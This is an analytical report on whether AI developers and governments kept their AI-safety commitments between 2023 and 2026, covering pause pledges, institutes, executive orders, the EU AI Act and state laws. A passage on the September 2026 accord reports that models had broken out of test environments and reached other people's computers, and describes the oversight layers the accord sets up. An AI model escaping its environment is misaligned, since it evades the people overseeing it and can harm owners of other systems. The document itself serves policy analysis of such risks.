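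Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose on news of the delay, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The price of a newly listed company moves for many reasons, but Bernstein's findings about research after a listing had suggested that going public would create pressure against such a delay.

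On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested basing the limits on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied within days that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, but he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on it. Unlike the delay, the proposal requires no sacrifice from OpenAI until others agree to it.

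### When costs fell due, or when rivals moved

| Date | What happened | Was the cost due? | Position on keeping the promise later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | OpenAI's safety team got much less compute than promised | Yes | Still promised |
| March 2025 | Google released a model without its safety report | Yes | Delivered weeks later |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to relax its rules if a rival did | No | Depends on rivals |
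| May 2025 | xAI missed its deadline for a framework | Yes | Delivered three months later |
| May 2025 | Anthropic added level 3 safeguards | Yes | Kept, after narrowing them |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause alone | Not yet | Depends on rivals |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Yes | Kept |
| By June 2026 | Google and Meta weakened their pause pledges | Not yet | Depends at least partly on rivals |
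| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training its next model | Yes | Had made no specific promise |

Companies have tended to be late with less expensive commitments. They delayed reports, frameworks and processors while agreeing that they owed them, which fits present bias. Keeping the pledges to stop training would have been far more expensive, and companies changed those pledges before they had to act on them. They referred to competitors in nearly all of those changes.

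An early withdrawal does not rule out present bias, though, because a sophisticated company would also drop a pledge early if it did not expect to keep it. A better test is whom the company wants to bind, because a company that fears its own impatience should be willing to bind itself whatever its rivals do, while one that fears its rivals will ask for rules that bind everyone.

Developers have mostly asked for rules that bind everyone. The June endorsements required a simultaneous stop, OpenAI's limits depend on an agreement, and Amodei wants legislation that could block the training of models whose safeguards have fallen behind. Gan's model of three racing labs predicts this preference for joint rules, which is the best evidence that rivalry, more than discounting, ended the pledges to pause.

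Neither explanation easily accounts for Anthropic's November delay, because the company took an immediate loss and no rival had agreed to match it. The loss may have been smaller than it sounds, or the company's leaders may care about safety more than either explanation assumes. Anthropic's reputation also attracts customers and recruits. Nolan describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which gave the company a further reason to act.

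### How much a few companies can settle

No company seems to have stopped training a model because its framework required it to, so the promise to stop, which is the most important one, has not been tested. The closest case is Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. Anthropic limited access to it in April 2026 and released a version with more safeguards in June, but the company went on training.

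The cases are also not independent. Suppose a company motivated by rivalry has a 70% chance of making its pause pledge depend on what competitors do, and a company motivated by impatience has a 30% chance. If four companies do so independently, the evidence favours rivalry by about 30 to 1. If one company led and the others copied its wording, there is only one observation, and it favours rivalry by 2.3 to 1. The true ratio is probably in between, because these companies read each other's frameworks and hire each other's staff.

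The public record is biased because outsiders see only published documents and occasional leaks. A company that openly rewrites its policy attracts press coverage, but one that quietly gives its safety team fewer processors each quarter leaves no public trace. The record is therefore most likely to miss small postponements, the kind of failure that present bias best explains. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could provide the missing evidence by recording how often staff put off safety work and the reasons they give.

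Two dates in 2027 will provide clearer tests. Anthropic has said what it wants to improve before it starts pretraining in January 2027. If it starts early with that work unfinished, and no rival has released anything new, impatience will be the likely explanation. The four-year period of OpenAI's original pledge ends in July 2027, when honouring it in full would cost the company very little. To check whether it did, an auditor would need only the amount of compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and a log of what its alignment researchers have used since.

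## Government commitments on AI safety since 2023

Governments began making promises about AI safety in the same year as the companies. They set up testing institutes, issued orders, passed laws and signed declarations at summits. Elections have since brought new leaders to power in the United States and the United Kingdom, so it is easier than with the companies to tell whether a commitment changed because leaders changed their minds or because new leaders replaced them.

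### An American order and an American institute

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest AI models report their training plans, security and safety test results to the government. The order also gave agencies dozens of tasks with deadlines, and in July 2024 the White House announced that they had finished every task due by then. The Commerce Department did not propose a rule requiring regular reports from the companies until September 2024, and had not completed it when Biden left office.

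Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Republican platform had promised this, so the revocation plainly resulted from the change of leadership. Trump also revoked Biden's discounting rules a few weeks later. Both houses of Congress had explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024 (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*) but never wrote the order's main duties into law.

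The American AI Safety Institute survived the same change of president. Biden's commerce secretary launched it in November 2023 to test advanced models. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a turn towards innovation and science. CAISI's new tasks included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. FedScoop reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

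Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under another name. The budget stayed at $10 million, which supports MacKenzie's view, but the new tasks support Carvao's.

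The institute probably outlasted the order because it was useful to people who could defend it. It gave companies a single government office to work with on testing, while the order's reporting duty gave them only paperwork. Early benefits also helped Norway's spending guideline last. But the institute cost so little that cancelling it would have saved almost nothing.

Congress has given CAISI little protection. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, the 2026 agreement sets aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research at CAISI's parent agency but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, which therefore has no guaranteed minimum. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million.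 Promising more money later could reflect present bias, but it could also mean that Congress is still learning what it costs to test AI models.

### When the same president changed direction

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI. The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine new models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Anthropic was already limiting access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

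New information explains this change better than discounting does. The same president moved towards more safety work, whereas present bias would have led him to put it off. The change was smaller than it looks, though. Biden had made reporting compulsory, whereas the new order disclaims any power to require licences or approval, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out.

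Three months later, a coalition was still asking the White House to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group where MacKenzie works. While the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government or a company has broken them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, is public and short. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of checks:

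- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The accord followed several disclosures that models had broken out of their test environments and reached other people's computers. It creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

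The signatories first set dates on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

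These deadlines test present bias better than most of the earlier pledges. Only weeks separate the promise from the due date, the same executives are in charge, and all six companies must act at once, so none can easily blame a rival. A company that missed its deadline while promising to meet it in the spring would closely resemble the naive agency. Meeting the deadlines would be less informative, because hiring an auditor costs a large company almost nothing and no date fixes when the auditor must finish, so a company could sign the contract on 31 December and show the auditor nothing until summer.

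### Britain changed the name and kept paying

In early 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became its AI Safety Institute that November. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it needed the money. Harstad and Kessler's model predicts this kind of promise from a government that expects to lose office. Sunak was far behind in the polls and lost the election in July 2024.

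The Labour government that replaced him renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. By 2025 the institute put its funding at £66 million a year. If officials spread the original £100 million evenly over the two financial years to March 2025, funding rose by about a third, from £50 million a year. The institute also launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Labour narrowed the institute's work but, despite the new name, kept the part concerned with severe harm.

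Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Kraus found the government still delaying its AI legislation in August 2025, although it had published a plan for the opportunities of AI. Among governments, this is the closest match to the agency that always plans to start next year, because the party that made the promise was still in power, a bill would have been politically difficult straight away, and ministers kept saying that they would legislate later.

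The delay has another plausible explanation. Trump took office six months after Labour did, and his administration objected loudly to foreign regulation of American technology companies. This gave ministers who worried about jeopardising a trade deal a new reason to wait.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties phased in over three years. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most other duties applied from August 2026, including rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of products like medical devices had until August 2027.

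In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI, mainly because the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. In spring 2026 Parliament and the member states both backed new fixed dates of December 2027 for systems such as hiring software (a 16-month delay) and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (a 12-month delay).

A consistent planner might well have done the same, since making companies comply without standards would have been expensive and might have achieved little. But Brussels caused part of the problem by being late. The Commission itself missed a February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. Some of the pressure also came from European leaders' fear of falling behind the United States and China. Sweden's prime minister had asked for a pause months before the Commission acted.

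The Commission resembles a present-biased planner in one respect, because it postponed a costly duty as the deadline approached while still endorsing the duty for later. A second postponement in 2027, if the standards were finished by then, would be much stronger evidence of present bias.

The delay did not affect the part of the Act that matters most for catastrophic risk, which has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to fine those developers from August 2026.

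France had tried to remove those duties before the law passed. It had proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in calling for self-regulation. Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. To explain the change, Kraus points to Mistral, a French developer that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, a former minister in Macron's government, warned that the Act could kill the company. France changed its position once it had its own AI company to protect, more than a year before Trump returned to office.

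### What the summits kept

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to identify the risks of advanced AI together, build policies in response, and meet again in 2024. The agreement included no spending figure. The signatories met again in Seoul, and a scientific report on AI risk that Britain commissioned for the summits has continued. The signatories therefore mostly kept the literal terms of the agreement.

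At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which the risks of an AI model would become severe, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit focused on investment and set no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement, though Britain objected partly that the statement did too little on national security.

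Later meetings moved further away:

- MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with the February 2026 declaration from New Delhi, which favours voluntary measures led by industry. The American delegation there announced "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
- The G7 countries had written a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Their 2025 statement on AI did not use the word "safety" once.
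- In September 2026 all G20 members endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation and advise against new agencies. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from the same week, opens with productivity and economic growth.

In a separate process, the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where the secretary-general called for a global system of governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

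The Seoul commitment to set risk thresholds lapsed mainly because it was not binding. Ministers had set a date, but no country could go to court or withhold payment if others missed it, and a different host chose the agenda for the next meeting. Britain's AI safety institute, by contrast, had a budget and staff who would have noticed if its funding stopped.

### Laws that hold companies to their own words

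Some American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. In Europe, the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models |
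|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

New York's legislature first passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, and the governor negotiated them down. The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine equals about 24 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in mid-2026.

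Fines deter even less when payment is delayed and uncertain. Suppose a developer has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.98, and expects a 50% chance of having to pay a fine two years after a breach. It will treat a $1 million fine as equivalent to paying about $336,000 today. If the developer sells $50 billion worth of services a year, the largest European fine is $1.5 billion, which it will treat as about $504 million. Of the two, only the European fine could outweigh the profit from launching a model early.

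The state laws have some of the features that helped commitments in public finance to last. An official outside the company, the attorney general, can sue, and the company pays the fine from its own money, whereas the Department of Energy does not pay from its own budget when it fails to collect nuclear waste. But the attorney general may be busy or friendly to the industry, and neither law gives customers or neighbours the right to sue when a company violates its framework.

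California also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore stops a company from quietly ignoring a promise but not from openly withdrawing it. The rule may still do some good, because a company that only wants to put off a cost must publish a reason, and outsiders can later check whether it was true. Investors in a publicly listed developer may also sue if it misled them about its safety practices.

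The federal government has been trying to remove these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI rules, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Potomac Law's *A Major Shift in US AI Governance Is Underway* explains that states that keep their rules may lose some funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. As of July 2026, Congress had still not enacted a proposed statute to override the state laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A president can revoke a predecessor's order alone but needs Congress or the courts to overturn California's law, and so far this has protected the law more than its penalties have.

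### A change of government or a change of heart?

| Date | What changed | Same leaders as before? | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | France opposed rules it had proposed | Yes | Rivalry |
| January 2025 | United States revoked the 2023 order | No | Change of leadership |
| February 2025 | Britain narrowed its institute's work | No | Change of leadership |
| February 2025 | Paris summit agreed no risk thresholds | Partly | Promise that bound nobody |
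| 2024 to 2025 | Britain kept delaying its AI bill | Yes | Present bias or American pressure |
| June 2025 | United States renamed its institute | No | Change of leadership |
| November 2025 | EU proposed delaying high-risk duties | Mostly | Missing standards and rivalry |
| June 2026 | United States sought early access to new models | Yes | New information |

Discounting is a possible explanation only where the same leaders stayed in power, which rules out the most conspicuous American reversals. It remains a serious possibility for the British bill and a weaker one for the European delay. Both cases concern rules that would impose costs on companies rather than government spending, though present bias is easiest to apply to a budget.

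Fox makes the best case that impatience plays some role. In March 2025, he argued that policymakers had little to gain and much to lose from safety work in the short term because the public was paying little attention. He thought the fear of losing a geopolitical race mattered more, though. In a 2024 survey he cites, 75% of American adults preferred safe development to racing ahead, but they did not care enough to make it an election issue. Fox expected some shock to change this within one to three years. He seems to have been right about the timing, since the American order and accord of 2026 both followed alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do to computer systems.

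Some of the reversals were reasoned changes of policy. In Paris, Vice President Vance argued that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He may be wrong about the danger, but his position does not imply impatience. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and raise incomes for decades, and who puts the risk of catastrophe near zero, will oppose costly safety rules at a discount rate of 1% as readily as at 7%, and perhaps more readily at 1%, because most of those benefits lie in the future. The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed mostly about the size of the risk and about who should manage it.

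It is hard to say how much of the wider retreat the American election caused. Kraus blames it for a good part, but he also names competition with China, lobbying and the evident usefulness of AI, and France changed its position before the election. The British, G7 and G20 decisions are not independent evidence, because those governments also respond to American policy. The record covers only three years and a single transfer of power in each of the two countries with the best-known institutes. It consists mostly of announcements, which give the reasons ministers were willing to state in public. A cabinet that dropped a bill because the next election was close would have cited timing or international alignment, and nothing published so far would contradict it.
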